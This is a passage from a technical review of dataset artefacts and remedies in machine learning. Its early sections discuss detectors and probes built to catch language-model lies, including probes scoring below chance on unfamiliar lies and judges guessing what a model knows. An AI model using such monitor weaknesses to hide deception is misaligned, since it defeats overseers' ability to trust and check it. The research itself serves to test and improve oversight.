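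The prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. Contradictory statements in two contexts are therefore weak evidence of a lie unless the model's belief stayed the same in both.

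These problems affected many of the labels. GPT-5's review changed about 25% of them overall, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models judge a message differently when told it is their own. The review was also imperfect: GPT-5 and a human annotator gave the same label to all ten cases they both judged that involved agreeing with a user, but to only seven of ten that involved misleading explanations.

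Random mistakes in the labels can't fully explain the poor transfer, since detectors trained on the same labels reached 0.95 on familiar lies. Any remaining mistakes would have to be consistent enough within each setting for a detector to learn them.

A definition of lying can produce questionable labels even when the model's belief is clear. EleutherAI, a research group, entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026 that used the definition from Liars' Bench, a collection of model lies. The group gives an example from the collection in which a model says that Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places the city in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench labels this deceptive, although no reader would be deceived.

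### Detectors that point the wrong way

After the contest, EleutherAI tested five probes on many different deception datasets. Each did very well on some but significantly below chance on at least one, giving lies lower scores than honest answers. The probes had therefore learned a pattern that was reversed in the new data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on data from Liars' Bench and found that more access to a model's internals did not always improve their performance on unfamiliar kinds of lie.

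A detector can also succeed without using any evidence from the answer it is judging. EleutherAI took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time. It paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologises and says it doesn't know. The reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the others, but its wording is identical. Three other language models acting as judges still distinguished the false replies from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether one of the judges could itself answer the question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

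The judges seem to have guessed what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves, which often works because models train on much of the same text. Unlike a writer's habit, this cue could remain useful after deployment. It would give the wrong answer if the monitored model didn't know a fact that the judge knows, and it can't help with lies about private matters such as the model's own instructions. A high score on a trivia test is therefore weak evidence that a judge can detect those lies.

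### Conversations written by a language model

Classifiers for other concepts can avoid the question of belief. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, many in matched pairs. One pair matches a town trying to stop a factory from polluting the sea with a teacher trying to revive interest in a school compost project.

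When McKenzie and colleagues first used GPT-4o to generate training data, it relied too much on particular words to signal the stakes. They then had it invent situations before writing messages for them, and removed the examples that were easiest to classify by vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words still labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly. Words such as "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, and "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" to low ones. "Crisis" will often indicate high stakes in real conversations too, but "whiskers" probably reflects GPT-4o's tendency to put pets in harmless scenes.

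The best probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on generated test conversations and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, including medical records and mental health posts. A word-counting classifier did far worse on the outside data, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. The probe still gave a false alarm about someone who used an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and the alarm disappeared when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

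The outside score probably somewhat overstates the probe's performance, because GPT-4o labelled these datasets as well as the training data, and McKenzie and colleagues left out conversations with middling stakes, which a deployed probe would also have to judge. The labels seem reasonable, because human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o about 87% of the time and with one another about 78%.

### How many generated examples a probe needs

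Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes for three purposes: recognising high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that do what the user asked. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and each probe received between 10 and 590 of them. For each test set, Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC after $n$ examples:

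$$A(n)=L+\frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}.$$

The score starts near $L$ and approaches $U$, and $k$ sets how abruptly it rises. The half-gain size, $m$, is the number of examples needed for half of the improvement. Suppose two probes start at 0.50 and approach 0.90, so each has made half its gain at 0.70. If one reaches 0.70 with 22 examples and the other with 164, those are their half-gain sizes. With $k=1$, they would reach 0.80 after 66 and 492 examples.

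Checkervarty found medians of 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. Probes trained on the target data itself, and tested on held-out parts of it, reached about 0.98 for all three purposes, so harder test data does not explain the difference. That score serves as a ceiling, and a lower score from training on generated examples reflects a shortcoming of those examples.

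Checkervarty divided the conversations into kinds, one for each test set, to explain the difference in half-gain sizes. The kinds for instruction following include refusing a harmless question, contradicting a passage the user supplied, and repeating the answer to an earlier question. For each kind, it compared training on that kind alone, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind.

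| Purpose | Half-gain size, own kind only | Half-gain size, whole mixture | Share of the gain kept without the own kind | AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 7 | 8 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Harmful replies | 7 | 18 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | 11 | 117 | 67% | 0.80 |

Each kind needs only about ten examples of its own. In the first two rows, examples of other kinds help in much the same way, so nearly everything in the mixture is useful. For instruction following, a probe that has learned to recognise needless refusals still has to learn separately about contradicted passages, and most of the mixture helps little with any one kind. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the gap in half-gain size, on a logarithmic scale, to this lack of mutual coverage, compared with 66% for real examples. Coverage here has a looser meaning than in the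 theory described earlier, because one kind can cover another without sharing any of its inputs.

A likely reason is that high stakes are often evident from a conversation's subject, whatever its format, while instruction following depends on how the reply relates to the request. The test pairs for instruction following shared the user's messages and differed only in the final reply, so their subject could not distinguish them.

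The transfer scores in the table also suggest artefacts. When Checkervarty tested the same probes on the outside test sets instead of generated conversations, their scores fell from 0.98 to 0.80 for high stakes, from 0.86 to 0.73 for harmful replies, and from 0.80 to 0.66 for instruction following. Probes trained on one kind of real example showed no such fall. The kinds of generated conversation therefore resemble one another more than the kinds of real example do, perhaps because the same language model wrote them all and used the same cues.

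This resemblance can mislead a developer who has only generated data. From the number of kinds $K$ and the transfer score $T$, Checkervarty estimates how many times more examples the whole mixture needs than a single kind:

$$\hat R=1+2(K-1)(1-T).$$

For instruction following, the rule gives an estimate of 3.0 with six kinds and the transfer score of 0.80 from generated examples, but the median measured across the test sets was 6.3. With real examples, the transfer score was 0.59 and the estimate was 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. Checkervarty describes the rule as accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

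More generated data did not always help. When the prompt only defined the concept, the average AUROC from one generator's instruction-following examples fell from 0.778 with 80 examples to 0.712 with 590. Even probes trained on generated examples of exactly the right kind levelled off at median scores between 0.84 and 0.96, while those trained on real examples of that kind reached 0.99 or higher. A half-gain size measures only how quickly a probe approaches its limit, which may be low.

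The half-gain sizes are also rough estimates. For a third of the curves that showed improvement, the plausible range for $m$ covered more than a factor of ten. The ordering of the three purposes is better supported, because it also held with three smaller models and with real examples.

### Why the results differ

Checkervarty's best results used prompts that described every kind of conversation in the test sets, and used real labelled conversations from the same sources to decide when to stop training. Hopkins and colleagues, by contrast, withheld whole kinds of lie from training. The score of 0.93 for high stakes and the score of 0.70 to 0.75 for unfamiliar lies therefore measure different things, and the second is closer to the position of a developer who can't predict how a model will lie.

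The type of detector probably matters less. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned language models, while the others mostly used probes. But when McKenzie and colleagues compared the two on high-stakes conversations, the probes did about as well as fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

The information that determines the label seems to matter more. The stakes of a conversation are usually visible in its text. The text also shows whether a reply follows an instruction, but only when the reply is compared with the instruction. Whether a false statement is a lie also depends on what the model believes. The text may not reveal that belief, and researchers have trouble establishing it even for examples they staged themselves. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and for most found only limited evidence that the models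 believed the opposite of what they said.

Training a detector on one kind of lie may help it catch other kinds as little as training on one kind of failed instruction helps it catch others. If so, a few examples of each new kind of lie might improve the detector more than thousands of familiar ones. Hopkins and colleagues did not try this. Someone would also first have to find and correctly label a few lies of the new kind, and researchers lack such examples for lies that nobody staged.

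## Trials of repairs

Researchers who find an artefact in a dataset can delete examples, collect new ones, edit existing ones or change how the model trains. Any of these repairs may raise the score on a test aimed at that artefact, but the model has improved more generally only if it also does better on data made in a different way. The fairest comparison is with a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Many trials omit either this comparison or the test on differently made data.

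### Deleting predictable examples

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, deletes examples that simple classifiers find too predictable. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a set of common-sense puzzles, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. The method first trains a language model on a small part of the dataset, sets that part aside, and uses the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers. It then repeats three steps:

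1. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and have it label the other.
2. Score each example by the share of these classifiers that labelled it correctly without having trained on it.
3. Delete a batch of the highest-scoring examples.

The process does not require anyone to identify the artefact in advance. It stops when too few examples exceed a chosen score or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

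Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI from about 550,000 examples to 182,000. They trained RoBERTa on the result and tested it on three collections of challenge examples, including the pairs in HANS without entailment:

| Test | All of SNLI | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: same words in another order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS: hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
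| HANS: hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| NLI Diagnostics: world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests: reasoning | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests: spelling and other noise | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Training on the filtered data produced large gains only on HANS, which tests for a single shortcut. On the broader tests, scores were about the same as with the full set, and on questions about sentence structure they were 2.7 points lower.

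Filtering photographs worked better than deleting them at random, but much worse than deleting none. Le Bras and colleagues trained networks on a filtered 40% of ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. The best network scored 10.4% after training on the filtered images, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on everything.

A stricter filter left 92,000 SNLI examples, on which RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. A large drop was likely, because the filter had used RoBERTa's representations to choose which examples to delete. People's accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter must have removed many examples that were easy for reasons other than artefacts. It may also have raised the share of wrong labels, which a classifier can't easily predict.

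Deleting examples can also create a new artefact. Suppose the word "no" appears in 800 contradictions, 100 neutral hypotheses and 100 entailments. Deleting all 800 contradictions would make it a sign of the other labels, whereas deleting 700 would leave it equally common under each label. Gururangan and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend this kind of balancing. They also point out that easy examples teach real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

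### Keeping the examples a model wavers on

Dataset cartography chooses examples by how a model's predictions change during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability $p_e$ that a model gave to the correct label of each example after each of $E$ passes through the data. They then calculated the average, which they call confidence, and the standard deviation, which they call variability:

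$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}.$$

Suppose a model gives an example's labelled answer probabilities of 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 over four epochs of training. The example's confidence is the mean, 0.60, and its variability is the standard deviation, 0.25, which makes it ambiguous to the model. Most examples have high confidence and low variability. Examples with low confidence and low variability often have wrong labels. In one WinoGrande puzzle, Jason gets into a financial hole, unlike Joel, because one of them managed his fortune poorly. The official answer is Joel, but it should be Jason.

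Training RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous third of SNLI gave 63.5% accuracy on NLI Diagnostics, compared with 61.8% for the full dataset and 60.4% for a random third. Accuracy on SNLI's own test barely changed. Similarly, with WinoGrande, accuracy on an older, independent set of puzzles rose from 86.0% to 87.6%. These gains are small, and the SNLI figures are each the best of three runs, but the models improved on separately made data after training on less than the full set.

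The method has to keep some easy examples. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most ambiguous examples in WinoGrande, keeping less than a quarter of the dataset, the model failed to learn. Replacing some of those examples with easy ones let it learn and improved its accuracy on WinoGrande itself, but lowered its accuracy on the independent puzzles.

### Audit-Prune

Namjoo and colleagues designed a filter, Audit-Prune, to remove the stylistic differences that their six-feature audit had found between true and false answers in the two-choice TruthfulQA. It scores each pair of answers by how far the pair reinforces the overall difference:

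$$b_i=\sum_{f=1}^{6}|\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf 1\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f>0\}.$$

Here $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the true answer's value for feature $f$ minus the false answer's, divided by the standard deviation of that feature in the dataset. $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average difference across all pairs, and $\beta_f$ is the feature's weight in the audit's logistic regression. The last factor is 1 if the pair's difference has the same sign as the average difference and 0 otherwise.

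Suppose true answers tend to be longer and contain more negation, and the regression gives negation a weight of 0.8. If a pair's true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negation than the false one but is shorter, negation adds 1.2 to the score and length adds nothing.

Audit-Prune deletes the pair with the highest score, refits the regression, recalculates the scores and repeats until the audit's AUROC is at most 0.53. It then restores any deleted pair that would not push the AUROC above that limit. On TruthfulQA, this reduced 790 pairs to 476 and lowered the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528. When Namjoo and colleagues calculated the scores only once and deleted pairs in that order without refitting, the AUROC never fell below 0.58. AFLite left it at 0.603 with the same number of pairs, though the comparison favours Audit-Prune, which targets the features that the AUROC measures.

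To see whether the cleaned data was also better for training, they trained true-or-false classifiers on the representations of nine language models. They tested the classifiers on 131 new "reversed" pairs, in which the false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true ones, and on the 131 neutral factual pairs mentioned earlier, which a language model wrote under instructions to answer naturally and not to adjust negation, hedging or length. On the reversed pairs, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 58.5%. Eight of the nine classifiers improved, five of them by a statistically significant amount. On the neutral pairs, average accuracy fell from 62.9% to 60.6%, and no individual change was significant. Training on random sets of 476 pairs gave 61.4%, so the smaller amount of data could explain most of the drop.

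Audit-Prune therefore made the classifiers rely less on the cues it removed, but did not make them better at recognising truth elsewhere. The neutral pairs are also an imperfect test, because the regression that used only the six style features scored 67.9% on them after training on the cleaned data, more than any of the nine language-model classifiers.

The cleaned set may still be useful for its main purpose, testing models. It ranked 14 language models much as the full benchmark did, with a correlation of 0.915, though random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961.

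### Writing examples to fool a model

In adversarial collection, workers try to write examples that a model mislabels, and they see the model's label for each one. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) was collected this way, and Dynabench is an online platform for doing so. ANLI seems to contain weaker cues than MultiNLI. The six features in the audit separated ANLI's labels less well than MultiNLI's, and models lost more of their advantage over guessing on ANLI when researchers deleted the nouns.

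Data with weaker cues is not always better for training. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without trying to fool a model, so the two groups should have been similarly skilled. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on varied tests from other sources.

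One likely reason is that the examples depend on the weaknesses of a particular model. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) makes this point about ANLI. If the model treats "no" as a sign of contradiction, workers can fool it by using "no" in entailments. Keeping only the successful attempts would then reverse the cue, much as deleting the contradictions would. Another model might not have that weakness.

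Researchers can update the model between rounds so that workers have to find new weaknesses in it. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compared this approach with using a fixed model and using no model, over many small rounds. By the twentieth round, workers facing the updated model were writing hypotheses such as "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which apparently require counting relatives in the text.

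Other collection methods change who writes the examples or what they are asked to write. On the Indonesian dataset *IndoNLI* (2021), hypothesis-only models scored about 60% on examples by ordinary writers and up to 14 points less on examples by experts. Those models had trained only on ordinary writers' examples, so the experts may simply have had different habits. SocialIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, takes wrong options from answers to a different question about the same situation. Suhr, Vania and colleagues explain in *Crowdsourcing Beyond Annotation* (2021) that this avoids the style people adopt when they write wrong answers deliberately. Han and colleagues required unlikely words with a similar aim. These methods can weaken a known cue, but a lower partial-input score does not show that models trained on the data do better elsewhere.

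### Editing examples to change the label

A counterfactual example is a copy of an existing example with a small edit that changes its label. Contrast sets use such examples to test models, but researchers have also used them for training. If a hypothesis containing "nobody" appears with its original premise as a contradiction and with an edited premise as an entailment, the word no longer predicts the label.

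Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a set of 8,300 examples, made up of 1,700 from SNLI and workers' edits of them. The model did better on MultiNLI than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than when trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. The edited set was also less varied than the ordinary one, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200.

One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which does not change the correct label. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on the edited set than after training on just the 1,700 originals, so the edits probably strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

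Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how edits can do harm. In their example, the premise describes a woman beside her two children, who are eating pizza. The original hypothesis is that the two children are eating something, and the worker changes "eating" to "drinking". The number "two" now appears with both entailment and contradiction, so the model learns to ignore it as if it were an artefact. The model may then miss the contradiction when another hypothesis mentions three children.

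One proof covers a linear model whose real features and artefacts are equally informative in the original data. Editing every real feature teaches the model to ignore the artefacts. But if the edited features make up less than about 77% of the real features' combined strength (the sum of their squared average values), the model does worse on test data where the artefacts no longer predict the label than it would have done without any edits.

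RoBERTa also did better on the type of edit it was trained on and worse on another. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions, while a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 74.9%. On edits that changed a negation, it scored 55.0% and the model trained on ordinary examples scored 69.3%. Adding more types of edit, without adding examples, improved accuracy on MultiNLI. But RoBERTa scored only 70.0% on MultiNLI when trained on the full set of workers' edits, compared with 73.8% when trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples.

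Language models can produce a wider range of edits. In *DISCO* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite different phrases in SNLI premises, then used another model to select the rewrites that seemed to change the label as intended. Human annotators confirmed the new label for 83% of a sample, about the same rate as for human edits, and the sample was much less repetitive. Training on about 75,000 of these examples improved results by about six points on average on tests of known weaknesses and two points on data from other sources. The models used for comparison had no added examples, so some of the improvement may have come from having more data.

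In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) aimed the edits at specific phrases, such as "Nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times in SNLI's training hypotheses, always in contradictions. GPT-5 mini edited premises so that hypotheses with such phrases received a different label, and two language models checked the results. The share of pairs for which a small network labelled both versions correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. But the test pairs came from the same editing process, and Román Jaimes did not test the network on a separately made dataset.

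Edits can also introduce new cues. For instance, a more accurate version of an answer may be longer, and a reward model trained to prefer it could learn to reward length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) tries to prevent this by also pairing both answers with an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. Neither answer is useful for that question, so the reward model should learn not to score the longer one higher for its length.

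### Training with a deliberately biased model

Product of experts leaves the data unchanged. Researchers first train a model that can use only the suspected artefact, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. They then train the main model with the biased one fixed beside it, multiplying the probabilities that the two give to each label:

$$p(y)=\frac{p_{\text{main}}(y)\,p_{\text{bias}}(y)}{\sum_k p_{\text{main}}(k)\,p_{\text{bias}}(k)}.$$

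Training adjusts the main model to raise the probability that it and a biased model together assign to the correct label. Researchers then discard the biased model and use the main model alone. Christopher Clark and colleagues applied this method to known dataset artefacts in 2019.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping", and the models give these probabilities:

| Label | Main model | Biased model | Product | Combined probability |
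|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.038 |
| Contradiction | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 0.923 |

With the usual training loss, the gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 minus that label's probability. If the correct label is contradiction, the size is 0.60 in ordinary training but only 0.077 here, so the main model learns little from an example that can be solved from the artefact alone. If the correct label is entailment, the size rises from 0.70 to 0.96, so the model learns more from an exception to the artefact.

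In the example that opened the discussion of theory, the cue was right 90% of the time in the dataset and 50% in use, while the real feature was right 80% of the time in both. If a biased model captured the cue perfectly, the main model would learn only the feature. Because it would ignore a cue that works in the dataset, the main model would score 80% on the held-out test instead of 90%, but it would score 80% in use instead of 50%. The method can also keep the main model from learning real evidence if the biased model has learned some of that too.

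In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (April 2026), Mathew reported that agreement with a hypothesis-only model on SNLI fell from 49.85% to 45.0%, while accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%. The method weights each example by about $1/c^{1.5}$, where $c$ is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in whichever label it prefers, rather than multiplying predictions as the title suggests. It therefore gives less weight to examples that the hypothesis-only model confidently gets wrong, such as an entailed "Nobody is sleeping", whereas a true product of experts would emphasise them.

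The drop in agreement is also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model only when that model was right, so their rate of agreement would equal the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, which Mathew gives as both 57.7% and 45.8%. If the lower figure is correct, the repaired model's agreement is close to a perfect model's. If the higher figure is correct, the original and repaired models both agreed with the hypothesis-only model less than a perfect model would. Mathew reports gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points on specially written tests of skills such as handling negation, but did not test the method on another existing dataset.

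### Weighting the worst-served groups

If researchers can label the artefact in each example, they can divide the data into groups and train the model to do well on the worst one. In Waterbirds, the groups are land and water birds on each kind of background. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which the largest groups dominate. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

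$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb E[\text{loss}_\theta(x,y)\mid \text{group } g].$$

Suppose 95% of the images show birds on their usual backgrounds, and a model is wrong on 2% of those and 40% of the others. Its average error is only 3.9%, but this method would concentrate on the 40% error rate.

Giving the few unusual examples extra weight may not help a large network that can memorise them, because its training loss on them will be close to zero whatever their weight. In 2020 Shiori Sagawa and colleagues recommended deleting examples from the larger groups instead, according to Le Bras and colleagues. Suppose a set contains images of two kinds of bird, with 475 of each kind on their usual background and 25 of each on the other one. Keeping 25 from every group makes the background useless as a cue but discards 900 of the 1,000 images. A better score for the worst group also does not show how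 the model would handle a new source, because it is still measured on the same kind of data.

### Mixing in real data

Domain randomisation and user simulators fitted to real conversations are meant to make the data more useful from the start. A developer with some labelled deployment data can also add it to the training set, which weakens an artefact by including examples where it doesn't predict the correct label.

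In the opening example, if a share $m$ of the training data comes from deployment, the cue is right in $0.9-0.4m$ of the examples. With 10% real data, it is still right 86% of the time, so the best classifier for the mixture still uses the cue instead of the feature. Real data has to exceed 25% of the mixture before the feature is more accurate than the cue. A developer with 1,000 real examples and 9,000 made ones could get the same effect by giving each real example slightly more than three times the weight. Less real data may be enough if the model can recognise which examples are real and learn to ignore the cue in those.

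A small amount of real data may also be enough when the simulated data is already good, as it seems to have been for the robot-grasping system RCAN. But the results described earlier compare only zero and 5,000 real grasps, so they don't show how quickly the benefit levelled off.

Román Jaimes varied the amount of edited data, from none to about 29,000 examples, with and without an equal number of ordinary SNLI examples. Training on the edited data alone steadily lowered accuracy on the SNLI validation set, from 89.4% to 84.1%. With the ordinary examples mixed in, accuracy stayed at about 88.4% and improved just as much on edited pairs. Román Jaimes tested only a one-to-one mixture, so a smaller share of ordinary data might have worked equally well.

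Crowd workers wrote the SNLI examples too, so this mixture preserved performance on the original dataset but did not bring the training data closer to deployment. The proposed explanation for the drop is that the network forgot what it had learned earlier. Changed class frequencies may also have contributed, because only about a sixth of the edited set was neutral, compared with a third of SNLI. The language models that checked the edits also had to treat anything a premise did not mention as absent from the scene, which can turn a neutral hypothesis into a contradiction.
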